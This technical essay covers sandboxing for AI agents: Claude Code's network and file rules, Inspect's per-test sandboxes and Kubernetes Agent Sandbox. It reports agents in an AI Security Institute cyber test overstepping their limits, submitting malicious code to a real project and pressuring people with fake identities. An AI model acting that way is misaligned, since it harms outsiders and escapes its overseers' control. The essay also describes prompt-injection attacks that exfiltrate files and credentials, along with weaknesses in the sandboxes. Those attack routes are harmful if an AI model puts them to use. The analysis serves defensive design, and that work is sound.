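Suppose one of the new packages includes a script that tries to send a file to an unlisted host. The script requests a connection through the proxy, and the host name fails the check in step 3. In Claude Code's manual mode, the command waits while the developer decides whether to allow the connection. If the developer refuses, the script gets a 403 error and the file stays on the machine. Claude Code adds the blocked host's name to the command's result so the model can see why the command failed.

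The script could also try to connect directly, without the proxy. This fails with an error such as "Network is unreachable", because the operating system gives the script no other route. The environment variables only help programs find the proxy, so the protection works even if a program doesn't use them.

This design blocks some legitimate programs too. Most database drivers and plain `ssh` ignore the proxy variables, so they can't connect even to an allowed host. A developer who needs one of them has to run it outside the sandbox, where the file rules no longer apply either, even though the program only needed network access.

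### What a domain allowlist can check

By default, the proxy checks the host name, and the port if the developer has specified one. It does not decrypt the traffic, so it can't inspect the page requested, the account used or the data sent. It therefore allows both downloads from and uploads to an allowed site.

The proxy also relies on the host name that the program supplies. Anthropic warns that code might use domain fronting, in which a connection that appears to go to an allowed host reaches a different one. It also warns that allowing a domain as broad as `github.com` could let data out. Many people can create accounts and upload files there, so an attacker may not need to disguise the destination.

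Claude Cowork had a failure of this kind even though its commands ran in a virtual machine. Anthropic explains that the allowlist had to include its own API. Somebody reported that a malicious file in the user's workspace could supply hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the allowlist.

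Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry should be understood as a "capability grant" covering every function available at that domain. In the notation of *Authority Is Not a String*, the test φ checked the host name but not the account or the operation. Anthropic narrowed the grant by adding another proxy, which inspects traffic to the API and passes only requests that carry the session's own token. This blocks requests that use the attacker's key while keeping the API reachable.

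Developers who need similar checks in Claude Code can supply their own proxy that decrypts traffic. Claude Code's allowlist, approval prompts and check for local addresses no longer apply to traffic sent to that proxy, so developers have to rebuild those protections themselves. For many projects, it is simpler to allow fewer sites and avoid any that accept uploads from anyone, including package services.

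An allowlist also needs separate rules for different tasks. If the developer permanently allows the registry so that the agent can install dependencies, the tests can contact it too. In auto mode, where a second model reviews actions, Claude Code can now allow access to a host for the duration of one command.

Developers who build directly on the sandbox runtime may have trouble giving simultaneous commands different network rules. Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, a review of release 0.0.65, found that commands running at the same time under one process shared a network policy, even when their file rules differed. Grida recommends a separate managing process for each set of permissions, or another component that can tell the commands' traffic apart.

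GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a more basic fault in an early version of the runtime, which did not properly enforce the network restriction when a policy listed no allowed domains. An empty allowlist, the strictest possible, could therefore leave the network open. Anthropic fixed the fault in version 0.0.16. A correct settings file does not prove that the backend enforces it, so anyone deploying a sandbox has reason to test it with a request that should be blocked.

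### Why file and network rules need each other

Without network rules, a malicious prompt can make Claude Code leak a user's credentials. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt that looked like ordinary setup instructions. One step was to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of the 25 times Anthropic ran the prompt.

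The instruction came from the user, so the model had little reason to treat it as an attack. The sandbox's default file rules would not have helped much either, because they let commands read credential files. A network rule that blocked the outside address would have kept the credentials on the machine. A rule against reading the file would also have worked if it covered Claude Code's own file tools.

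Without file rules, an agent can undermine the network rules. Anthropic lets developers turn off file restrictions while keeping the network allowlist, but warns that a command could then change Claude Code's settings or a program that runs later. The next run might start with wider network access, or the altered program might run outside the sandbox, even though the allowlist worked correctly during the first run.

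A repository's own settings can't turn off the file restrictions. Only the developer's personal settings, an administrator's settings or an option given when starting Claude Code can. Other settings that loosen the sandbox are less protected. For example, a repository can list commands to run outside the sandbox, unless the developer or an administrator has locked the sandbox against such changes. These commands still go through the normal permission checks, but it is odd to let a downloaded project influence its own containment.

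### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

Blocking all access to a credential protects it, but also prevents sandboxed commands from logging in with it. Claude Code can instead mask the credential, which lets a command use it without being able to read it.

Suppose a developer stores a GitHub token in an environment variable. With masking on, each sandboxed command receives a placeholder instead. When a command sends the placeholder to `api.github.com`, the proxy replaces it with the real token and forwards the request. If the developer has limited the real token to GitHub's address, a malicious script that sends the variable to another site leaks only the placeholder. Without that limit, the proxy usually inserts the real token in requests to every allowed domain.

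The proxy has to decrypt a request to make this substitution, and decryption requires an experimental setting. If the developer forgets to turn it on, the placeholder reaches GitHub unchanged and the login fails, but the token remains secret.

To mask a file on Linux, Claude Code gives commands a copy with a placeholder in place of the secret. The developer can supply a pattern that identifies the secret, but if the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default leaves the real file readable. Anthropic recommends blocking the whole file if a pattern might not match. On macOS, Claude Code blocks masked files, so programs that need them to log in don't work inside the sandbox.

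Like Anthropic's vault, masking prevents theft but not misuse, so the rule for estimating reach has to count the powers of masked credentials too.

In Claude Code's cloud version, the sandbox holds a limited Git credential that works only with a separate proxy. The proxy checks the credential and the requested operation, including whether a push goes to the configured branch, and then adds the real GitHub token. According to Anthropic, this keeps the token outside the sandbox and prevents code inside from pushing to arbitrary branches. The branch restriction matters more when the danger is a mistaken agent, which has no use for a stolen token but may well push to the wrong branch.

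### Fixed boundaries and approval prompts

Claude Code originally relied on the developer to approve most commands and file changes. Anthropic found that users approved about 93 percent of these prompts and paid less attention as they saw more of them. Most commands in ordinary programming are probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users were careless. But someone who has approved dozens of harmless commands is less likely to notice a dangerous one.

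A fixed boundary applies equally to the first command and the hundredth. It also limits what a command can do when it runs, which a person often can't judge from the command's text. For example, a developer who approves `npm test` approves whatever the project's test code does, and few developers will read all of that code first.

Anthropic reported that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 percent in its internal use. It did not publish the number of users, their tasks or the length of the comparison. Anthropic also wrote that the sandbox "safely" reduces prompts, but the figure measures only interruptions, and the company gave no count of harmful commands that the sandbox stopped or missed. The safety claim depends on whether the argument for boundaries is sound and whether this sandbox enforces its boundaries.

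The main objection to the sandbox is that Claude Code offers several ways around it, and its defaults favour letting the developer work without interruption.

| Event | Default response | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox can't start | Claude Code runs commands without it | `failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code exit |
| A command fails inside the sandbox | The model may ask to run it outside | `allowUnsandboxedCommands: false` disables these retries |
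| A command contacts an unlisted host | In manual mode, Claude Code asks the developer | `strictAllowlist` refuses the connection |

The first default is hard to defend for anyone who relies on the sandbox, because a missing package on Linux can remove every restriction. The second leaves some of the problem that the sandbox was meant to solve. Developers see fewer prompts, but a tired developer who approves one can now let a command run without any of the file and network rules.

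Claude Code also applies standing approvals, such as a rule that allows `curl` commands, when it retries a command outside the sandbox, so a command they cover runs without a new prompt. In the mode that bypasses permission prompts, retries run without approval unless a specific rule requires it, and commands can reach unlisted hosts unless the developer has locked the allowlist. Developers who turn off prompts because they trust the sandbox should therefore turn on all three stricter settings.

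In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because developers have to configure the sandbox for each new need. Docker does not work inside it. If strict settings make ordinary work fail too often, some people will turn the sandbox off, so it is better to make an exception for one command.

The sandbox also doesn't block permitted actions that the user didn't want. Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes a case in which an agent deleted remote Git branches after misreading an instruction. If the sandbox's domain rules allow GitHub and the agent has a valid credential, they won't stop such a deletion. An attentive person might stop it, or auto mode's classifier might, which is a model that reviews proposed actions in the user's place.

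Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions. On a separate set of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, it missed 17 percent, or about nine. Although the second set is small, the result shows that the classifier can't replace a boundary. It is more useful for actions that the boundary has to permit, such as a push to GitHub.

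Another way to reduce prompts is to let the agent make changes provisionally and have the user review them together. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) introduces YoloFS, a file system that takes this approach. On 112 routine tasks, it needed less user interaction than the baseline and matched its success rate. Reviewing a finished set of changes is often easier than judging commands one at a time, but rejecting the changes can't undo a network request, so this approach would work well alongside a strict allowlist.

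It is probably best to use fixed rules to block actions the task never needs, such as reading private keys or contacting unknown hosts, and to require approval for rare actions that are sometimes right but hard to reverse. In an unattended run, nobody can give that approval, so the agent should not have permission to take those rare actions.

### Files that outside programs trust

A file written inside a sandbox can cause harm later if a trusted program outside acts on it. Pillar Security found this in July 2026 with four coding tools other than Claude Code, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Under the rule for estimating reach, the outside program counts as a shared service, so the estimate should include everything that program can change, even if the agent's own process never leaves the sandbox.

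Write access to a whole project folder is too broad, because the folder may contain settings that other programs load automatically, alongside the source code the agent needs to edit. The developer should grant write access based on what will later use each file, and keep files that control programs outside the sandbox read-only.

By default, Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to a set of protected paths inside the writable folders, including the files from which Claude Code loads its settings and code. Allowing writes to the surrounding folder doesn't remove this protection. But Anthropic can't know every program a developer runs, so teams have to add their own protected files.

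After an agent has worked in a project, it would also make sense for programs outside the sandbox to ignore any changed settings until a person has reviewed them. Anthropic used a similar delay to fix flaws in Claude Code. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, it received three reports of Claude Code acting on a project's contents before the user had agreed to trust the folder. The company fixed these flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's decision.

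## Inspect: one sandbox for each test case

Claude Code's sandbox limits each command, but all commands run in the same project folder, so a file left by one run can affect the next. Developers usually want this because the agent is supposed to build on its earlier work, but people testing a model usually don't. If the model installs a missing package while solving one problem, and the package is still there for the next, the second score no longer measures what the model can do from a clean start.

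The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released Inspect, an open-source framework for testing language models, in 2024. In Inspect, a sample is a single test case, and a task is a set of samples with instructions for running and scoring them. According to Inspect's *Sandboxing* guide, every sample gets its own sandbox, even if the developer defines the sandbox only once for the whole task.

### The sandbox interface

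Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends in commands, which can then launch other programs. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* presents this separation as a security benefit because nothing happens inside unless Inspect starts it, but that is true only of the first step. The separation does more to protect Inspect's own process, although AISI expects that sandboxed agents may one day try injection attacks against it.

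Tools, agents and scorers (the code that marks an answer) use the sandbox through three main calls.

| Call | What it does | Default limits | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| `exec()` | Runs a command | 10 MB of output; no time limit unless the caller sets one | Docker keeps only the end of the output; a timeout raises an error |
| `read_file()` | Reads a file from the sandbox | 100 MB | The call raises an error |
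| `write_file()` | Writes a file, creating any missing folders | No documented size limit | Not applicable |

The size limits protect the evaluator's machine from runaway output, and the evaluator can raise both. The limit on `exec()` is easier to miss because the call still reports success, so a scorer that expects complete results could receive only the last part. The guide recommends writing large command outputs to a file, which the scorer can then read with `read_file()`.

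If a command exceeds its time limit, the adapter may rerun it up to twice, in case the container service caused the timeout. This is harmless for a command that lists files, but a command that adds a record to a database could add it three times. The caller can turn retries off.

AISI's *Sandboxes* guide asks people who write adapters to report why a timeout occurred. The command may have passed its deadline, the sandbox may have failed to respond, or the adapter may be unable to determine which. A scorer can then give zero to a program that ran too long without also penalising the model for a Docker fault. Older adapters give no reason, and scorers have traditionally counted all their timeouts as wrong answers.

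The file calls can also specify which sandbox account to use for reading or writing. An adapter that can't apply this setting must raise an error before it touches any file. If the caller doesn't specify an account, the sandbox uses its default, which may be root, the account with full control. A tool that reads files for the agent could then open an answer file that the agent's own account can't.

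Inspect has two built-in backends, Docker and `local`. The `local` backend provides no sandbox, so AISI recommends it only when the evaluation already runs inside another sandbox. Separate packages add Kubernetes, virtual machines and hosted services. For example, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Sandboxes* runs the sandboxes on Daytona or Modal while Inspect runs on the evaluator's machine.

### Setting up and cleaning up

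Each adapter supplies functions (hooks) that create and delete its sandboxes. Inspect or the evaluator calls these hooks, so the agent doesn't need permission to delete its own sandbox.

| Hook | When it runs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `task_init()` | Once per sandbox configuration, before the tasks start | Slow preparation, such as building container images |
| `sample_init()` | At the start of each sample | Creates the sample's sandbox |
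| `sample_cleanup()` | At the end of each sample | Deletes that sandbox |
| `task_cleanup()` | Once per sandbox configuration, after the tasks end | Deletes anything that remains |
| `cli_cleanup()` | When a person runs the clean-up command | Deletes leftovers from earlier runs |

If an evaluator presses Ctrl+C while Inspect is running a test case, the interruption may stop `sample_cleanup()` halfway, in which case `task_cleanup()` deletes the remaining containers. If the evaluator interrupts that too, the containers remain until somebody runs `inspect sandbox cleanup docker`. A crash of the whole Inspect process would presumably have the same result, since no hook can run afterwards. E2B gives a sandbox its own expiry time, but none of these five hooks does.

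The clean-up command removes every Docker environment that Inspect created, unless the evaluator names a single one to remove. Naming one is safer on a shared machine, because the command could otherwise delete sandboxes that a colleague's evaluation is still using.

Evaluators can also switch off automatic clean-up to examine a container after a test. Inspect then prints each container's ID and the command to delete it. A program the agent left running may continue until someone deletes the container, which matters most if the container has network access.

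### Default network and file settings

Inspect's Docker sandboxes have no network access by default. If the developer supplies no configuration, or only a Dockerfile (the instructions for building an image), Inspect generates a file with the setting `network_mode: none` for Docker Compose, the tool that starts the containers.

A developer's own Compose file completely replaces the one Inspect generates, including its network setting. Docker Compose normally allows outbound internet access, so a developer who adds a file only to limit memory also opens the network, unless the file repeats `network_mode: none`. As with a change of provider in OpenAI's SDK, a rule can disappear without an error. Inspect would be safer if it kept the network off until a file explicitly opened it, although the same Compose file would then behave differently in Inspect and in Docker.

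Inspect already does not let a Docker sandbox start with write access to a host folder unless the developer adds a setting whose name begins with `unsafe`. Without this protection, an agent with write access to the task's folder could edit the Compose file and give later samples more privileges.

Inspect requires the same setting for storage volumes with custom names. Two samples that use a volume with the same fixed name could share its contents, even though each has its own container. These checks cover only mounted storage, so a developer can still undo the isolation by starting a container in privileged mode or giving it access to Docker's control socket.

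### Tools, host and network as separate choices

AISI's toolkit divides isolation into three parts: which tools the model gets, how strongly the sandbox protects the host, and what network access is allowed. Many tests need a different level of restriction for each part.

A test might require the model to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and read a secret file. The model needs a shell and Python, because the test measures whether it can write and run its own attack. The tool restrictions should therefore be loose.

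The host should be strongly protected, because a model that is good at finding flaws in servers may also find one in the container system. Inspect's guide warns evaluators not to rely on an account with few permissions inside the container, since a capable model may gain root there. For high-risk tests, AISI offers a plugin for Proxmox, a system that runs virtual machines. In SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of containers, AISI similarly runs each container inside a hardened virtual machine.

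The test needs an internal network, which connects only the agent's machine and the server it is supposed to attack. `network_mode: none` would cut the agent off from that server, while ordinary internet access would let it attack others. Inspect allows several machines in one sample, so each of the 200 cases can have its own attacker and server, and no agent can damage another agent's target.

A single scale from low to high security would not suit this test, because the lowest setting would endanger the host and the highest would remove the shell or network connection the test depends on.

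Inspect's `web_search()` tool doesn't use the sandbox, so it can still search the internet when the container has no network. Custom tools can also run code in Inspect's own process. An evaluator who wants a test without internet access has to check the list of tools as well as the Compose file.

The contents of the sandbox need checking too. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had put OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform and tried to hide from the agent where it was running. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

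### Choosing the isolation unit for 200 cases

Suppose an evaluation runs 200 independent cases one after another, and each case takes 15 commands. The evaluator could create a new sandbox for each command, each case or each session of 20 cases, or use one sandbox for the whole batch. The table assumes that the sandboxes share no storage or services and that their isolation works.

| One sandbox per | Sandboxes started | Later cases that one case could contaminate | Time spent starting containers |
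|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 3,000 | 0 | 15 minutes |
| Test case | 200 | 0 | 1 minute |
| Session of 20 cases | 10 | Up to 19 | 3 seconds |
| Batch | 1 | Up to 199 | 0.3 seconds |

The last column uses Wang and Zheng's figure of roughly 300 milliseconds to start Docker without administrator rights. It leaves out the time spent building images, copying files and running setup scripts. Building images takes the longest of these, but Inspect's `task_init()` hook needs to build an image shared by all 200 cases only once. Setup scripts run for every sample, so a slow one could easily take longer than starting the containers.

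A separate sandbox for each command gives the most separation, but the previous command's changes are lost. The agent could install a package and then find it missing when it runs the tests. A server started by one command would be gone before the next could contact it. The runtime could copy files from each sandbox to the next, but it would also copy any harmful ones.

A new sandbox for each command works well for tests that run one short program and check its output, but most agent tests need files to persist between steps. Start-up time is the weaker objection, because 3,000 starts would take only 18 seconds at the 6 milliseconds that Wang and Zheng report for Sandlock.

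Long sessions have the opposite problem, because each case can contaminate the ones that run after it. In a group of *g* cases that run in order, the *i*th case can contaminate *g* − *i* later cases, for an average of (*g* − 1)/2. That average is 9.5 for a session of 20 and 99.5 for the full batch. If the cases run at the same time, each one can affect all the others in its group.

The contamination can be accidental. One case may leave a program running that uses most of the memory, so the next case times out. Another may leave notes that contain part of a later answer. The scores then depend on the order of the cases, and an evaluator could mistake the resulting changes between runs for ordinary variation in the model.

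Some tests need a longer session, such as a test of whether an agent learns from its earlier work. OpenAI's hosted sandboxes for its Agents API keep their files from turn to turn within a session. At the end of each turn, the service also publishes copies of the files in an output folder. Later commands can't change these copies, so an evaluator could score them while the agent continues to use the live files.

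For 200 independent problems, one sandbox per case is the best choice. The agent keeps its work for as long as it needs it, and an accident in one case can't affect the next. Isolation units can also be nested. NVIDIA's *Sandbox Orchestration* describes an evaluator with separate levels of isolation for the whole evaluation, each benchmark and each problem, so an outer boundary may still contain a failure that gets past the innermost one.

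Giving each test case its own sandbox still leaves two risks. A scorer that runs in the agent's sandbox may use files or programs that the agent has altered, so important checks should run on copies outside that sandbox. An agent that escapes through a kernel bug could also reach every other container running at the time. By default, Inspect runs up to two Docker sandboxes per processor at once, or 32 on a machine with 16 processors.

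### The July 2026 incident

Permitted network access led to a serious incident at AISI in July 2026, during a test of how well models could attack simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models, in virtual machines that separated the agents from the institute's other systems. It doesn't identify the framework used for the test.

AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a human attacker. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. None of the agents escaped its sandbox.

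In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. It then used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer recognised the danger and refused. The agent also sent people messages and files through an online file-transfer service to try to persuade them or their coding tools to run malicious code. AISI found no evidence that this caused real-world harm, but wrote that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it had depended on people being vigilant.

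Agents in separate runs also made contact. One left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* adds that an access token in a public post let agents in other runs take over the same GitHub account. Open internet access gave every run the same services. The table for 200 cases would give zero contaminated cases here only because it assumes that runs share no services. Under the rule for estimating reach, accounts that an agent creates outside the sandbox also count, even if the agent started with no credentials.

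The activity began on July 25. AISI discovered it on July 28, when general security monitoring detected traffic leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. This ended the agents' access, but what they had left on GitHub remained, so AISI worked with GitHub to delete it and notify the users involved.

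AISI acknowledged that it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough. It promised to extend the detailed network controls it already used in all its other evaluations to its simulated networks, to require a positive reason for granting internet access, and to introduce monitoring that could flag or block actions during a run. It also promised to check that each task could be solved in the intended way, because faulty instructions had led some agents to treat the intended solution as impossible.

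The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests in the meantime. On October 1, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that the promised changes were in place and most evaluation work could resume.

The agents had no specific instruction to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet. Such an instruction might have helped, but the agents could still have ignored it. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards. It recommends limited permissions, short-lived credentials that can be revoked quickly, and tested emergency shutdown procedures.

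A prompt can also be wrong about the network, as it was in four earlier incidents at a different evaluator. Anthropic explains that Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. A test request to an outside address would have revealed the misconfiguration, but it would not have helped AISI, whose network was working as intended.

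If agents need the internet only to download tools, the evaluator can install the tools beforehand or provide a read-only mirror. Either makes the test somewhat less realistic, because a human attacker can search for anything. That is acceptable for most tests, since open-source maintainers never agreed to take part.

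## Kubernetes Agent Sandbox: lifetime and deletion as declared settings

Inspect deletes its own sandboxes, so if its process crashes, containers can remain until someone removes them. Agent Sandbox, an open-source extension to Kubernetes, can store a sandbox's end time in Kubernetes. A separate program can then delete the sandbox on time, even if the runtime has crashed.

Kubernetes is an open-source system that runs containers on a group of machines called a cluster. People declare what should exist, and programs called controllers keep comparing the declaration with what is running and correct any difference.

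Kubernetes runs containers in pods, which are groups of one or more containers on the same machine. Its older tools suit sets of pods, such as identical copies of a web server, but an agent's workspace is usually a single pod that must keep its own files and address. Google introduced Agent Sandbox for such workspaces in November 2025, in *Unleashing autonomous AI agents*. Agent Sandbox's *Overview* gives 1.0.2 as the version to install. Agent Sandbox objects use the v1beta1 format, and the *v1alpha1 to v1beta1 Migration Guide* warns that version 1.0.0 removed the older v1alpha1 format.

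### Four objects

| Object | What it declares | Who usually creates it |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | One pod with a stable host name and, if needed, its own disks | A controller, or an operator directly |
| SandboxTemplate | The image, isolation, disks and network rules for a group of sandboxes | An administrator |
| SandboxWarmPool | How many unused sandboxes to keep ready from one template | An administrator |
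| SandboxClaim | A request for one sandbox from a pool, with its lifetime | A user or the runtime |

This division limits what a user can request. According to Agent Sandbox's *Runtime API*, a claim must name a pool, and by default it can't add disks or environment variables. An administrator can allow both, but a claim that uses them has to wait for a new pod, because Kubernetes can't add them to a running pod.

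A claim can add labels to its pod, but only under approved domain names. Kubernetes network rules select pods by their labels, so a user who could choose any label might make a sandbox look like a trusted component.

### From claim to deletion

Suppose Alice's runtime needs a workspace for a coding agent.

1. The pool's controller has already started several sandboxes from the template. The runtime creates a claim, and the claim's controller assigns it one of the waiting sandboxes. The pool's controller then starts a replacement.
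2. The runtime sends commands to the sandbox, often through a router that forwards each request to the right pod. Files on the sandbox's disks survive the loss of the pod, but files elsewhere in the container do not.
3. To pause the sandbox, the runtime changes its `operatingMode` to `Suspended`. The Sandbox controller ends the pod, along with any running programs, but keeps the disks.
4. To resume, the runtime changes the mode back to `Running`. The controller creates a new pod and reattaches the disks. The pod's IP address can change, but its host name stays the same.
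5. At the scheduled time, a controller deletes the pod. Whether the disks survive depends on the shutdown policy and on which object contains it.

Agent Sandbox's *Documentation* also says that a paused sandbox resumes automatically when a network connection arrives. The *Overview* lists this only as a desired feature, so a runtime should not depend on it.

An ordinary pause loses what is in memory. On GKE, Google's hosted Kubernetes service, a snapshot can preserve both memory and files, but Agent Sandbox's *Snapshots* limits this to sandboxes that use gVisor and runtimes that use the Python SDK. With the recommended settings, a sandbox restores only its own snapshots. Operators can instead start a pool of sandboxes from one saved sandbox. This saves preparation time but also copies any secret or malicious program in the saved sandbox into every new one. GKE stores snapshots as separate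 objects, so anyone deleting a sandbox to remove private data should check for snapshots too.

None of these steps revokes a credential. Agent Sandbox's *Kata-Isolated Per-Owner Agent Warm Pool on AKS*, an example for Microsoft's hosted Kubernetes service, gives every agent's pod the same API key for a model provider. The key remains valid after a sandbox is gone, so an attacker who has copied it can keep using it. If a sandbox pauses and resumes, the new pod receives the key again.

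### Two settings called Retain

Both the Sandbox and the SandboxClaim have a `shutdownTime` and a `shutdownPolicy`. The default policy for both is `Retain`, but it keeps different things.

| Object and policy | Pod at expiry | Disks created for the sandbox | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox, `Retain` | Deleted | Kept | The disks and a Sandbox marked as expired |
| Sandbox, `Delete` | Deleted | Deleted | Neither |
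| SandboxClaim, `Retain` | Deleted | Deleted | A claim marked as expired |
| SandboxClaim, `Delete` | Deleted | Deleted | Neither |

Kubernetes deletes the disks along with the Sandbox object that owns them. When a claim expires under `Retain`, its controller keeps the claim but deletes the Sandbox, and therefore the disks. An operator who has used `Retain` on a Sandbox could easily expect the same setting on a claim to keep the agent's files. A name such as `RetainRecord` would be clearer.

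A disk that an operator creates separately can outlast the sandbox. Google Cloud's *Manage Agent Sandbox storage* gives an example in which the disk remains after the Sandbox is deleted. This works well for a single workspace. But if a template names one of these disks, every sandbox in the pool refers to the same storage. Fixed volume names in Inspect carry the same risk. For pools, having the runtime copy results out is safer.

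### Time limits

Agent Sandbox has a setting for only one of the three clocks described earlier.

| Limit | Setting | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Per command | None | The runtime, or a program such as `timeout`, has to stop the command |
| Idle | None | The runtime has to track activity and pause or delete the sandbox |
| Total lifetime | `shutdownTime` | A working controller |

The `shutdownTime` is a date and time rather than a duration, so pausing a sandbox doesn't delay its expiry. If Alice's runtime sets a 30-minute lifetime and pauses the sandbox after 10 minutes, the sandbox still expires 20 minutes later. A sandbox with no `shutdownTime` never expires.

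A runtime could use the setting as an idle limit by setting a later time after every command. It would then have no total limit, because one field can't set both limits.

Claims also have a setting called `ttlSecondsAfterFinished`, which starts a timer when the sandbox's work ends. It suits a sandbox that runs one script and exits. But unless the template sets a different `restartPolicy`, Kubernetes restarts a container whenever it exits, so the work never counts as finished and the timer never starts. The Agent Sandbox project calls the result a "zombie" sandbox, which sits idle and uses resources until somebody deletes it. The project recommends setting the restart policy to `Never` for single tasks and adding a `shutdownTime` wherever containers may restart.

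### A command still running at minute 30

Suppose Alice's runtime claims a sandbox at 14:00 through the Python SDK, with `shutdown_after_seconds=1800`. The SDK sets `shutdownTime` to 14:30 and the shutdown policy to `Delete`. The agent edits the project for 26 minutes, then starts a test run that takes ten minutes and writes its report at the end.

At 14:30, the claim's controller starts deleting the sandbox. Kubernetes signals the container's main process to stop, but that process may not pass the signal on to the tests. By default, a pod has 30 seconds to shut down, according to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*. Kubernetes then kills whatever is still running, as Google Cloud's *Kubernetes best practices* explains. The tests therefore end at about 14:30:30, more than five minutes before they would have finished.

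The tests never write their report, but losing the 26 minutes of edits may be worse. The edits are deleted with the sandbox's disks unless the runtime has already copied them out. They would have survived if an operator had created the Sandbox directly, with the `Retain` policy and the project on one of its disks.

A longer shutdown period could let the tests finish, but it would give hostile code the same extra time. It is better for the runtime to reject commands that can't finish before the deadline. If a sandbox lasts *L* minutes, a command may take up to *c* minutes, and copying the results takes *s* minutes, the last safe time to start a command is *L* − *c* − *s*. For a 30-minute sandbox with a two-minute command limit and one minute for copying, that is minute 27. The ten-minute test run would have to start by minute 19 or get a later deadline.

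### Who may delete a sandbox

People and programs manage a cluster by sending requests to its API server, which checks whether the sender has permission. Under role-based access control (RBAC), a role lists types of object and the actions its holder may take on them, such as create, update or delete. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* explains that roles can only add permissions, so no role can remove a permission that another grants.

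The clearest way to separate users is to give each one a namespace, a named section of the cluster with its own permissions. Alice's runtime gets a role that lets it create, read and delete claims in her namespace, and Bob's gets the same role in his. Neither can delete the other's sandboxes unless it also has a broader role. However, a claim identifies its pool only by name, so each namespace apparently needs its own pool. Fifty users with two spare sandboxes each would keep 100 pods waiting.

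Sharing a namespace has less overhead but is harder to secure, because RBAC can't grant deletion by owner or label. RBAC can limit deletion to claims with particular names, but an administrator or trusted program would have to update the role for every new claim. It can't restrict `deletecollection`, which deletes many objects at once, by name. It is simpler to let runtimes create claims but not delete them, and leave deletion to the timer.

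Even then, a runtime shouldn't have general permission to update claims. A runtime with that permission could set the `shutdownTime` of Bob's claim to the current time, and the controller would delete Bob's sandbox. It could also extend its own deadline, so an operator who wants a firm limit has to withhold the permission or add a check on changes. The original claim needs a check too, because the runtime chooses the time in it.

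A runtime that can pause a sandbox by updating the Sandbox object's `operatingMode` setting can also change its image or service account, because RBAC can't limit an ordinary update to one field. These changes take effect when the sandbox resumes. A small trusted service that accepts only requests to pause or resume would prevent this. Runtimes should also create claims instead of Sandboxes, because whoever creates a Sandbox directly chooses all of its pod settings.

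Crabbox's *agent sandbox* describes an adapter that takes some of these precautions. A diagnostic command checks that the adapter has the permissions it needs. Each claim the adapter creates has ownership labels and a `shutdownTime`, so a sandbox should still expire if the adapter crashes. The labels can help Crabbox identify its own claims, but they don't prevent another program with delete permission from deleting those claims.

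### A service account inside the sandbox

A service account is an identity that Kubernetes gives to programs. Kubernetes normally puts a service account token in each pod, so any code there automatically has the account's permissions. Agent Sandbox leaves the token out of sandboxes made from a template unless the template enables it. A Sandbox that an operator creates directly doesn't get this safer default.

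An operator might give an agent its runtime's token so that the agent can start helper sandboxes. If the runtime can create and delete claims in a shared namespace, the agent can then do the same. An instruction planted in a web page could make the agent delete every other user's sandbox in that namespace, or create new ones until the cluster runs out of resources.

The built-in `edit` role would be worse, because it lets its holder read the namespace's secrets and run pods as any service account there. Under the rule for estimating reach, each of those secrets and accounts is a new starting point. A token for an account with no roles is much less dangerous, because it allows little beyond reading basic information about the cluster.

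An agent that needs helpers can ask the runtime to create them. The runtime can then limit their number, and the agent never has permission to delete anything.

### The agent, the runtime or a timer

An agent that is allowed to delete its own sandbox can release the machine as soon as it finishes. It can also destroy the evidence of what it did, by mistake or because of a planted instruction. The operator would then have only the records stored elsewhere.

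Taking away the agent's token does not entirely prevent this. If `ttlSecondsAfterFinished` is zero and the container doesn't restart, code can trigger the deletion of the sandbox and its disks by making the main process exit, for example by using up its memory. A one-hour delay would give the runtime time to copy the evidence. The `failedPodPolicy` setting can also cause evidence to be lost. By default, a failed pod stays in place for inspection, but `Recreate` deletes it and starts another. The disks survive, but files elsewhere in the failed container do not.

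If only the runtime may delete the sandbox, the agent can't use the API to remove evidence. But a runtime crash can then leave the sandbox orphaned, with no program managing it. An orphaned sandbox costs money and may still be running the agent's programs with the same network access and credentials.

A timer works without the runtime, but it expires whether or not the work is finished. It would end Alice's test run and leave an idle sandbox running until the deadline. A human operator can tell whether the work is finished, but may be slow to notice an orphan and can delete too much at once. Uninstalling Agent Sandbox includes removing its object definitions from the cluster, which deletes every sandbox in every namespace. The project recommends listing all sandboxes first.

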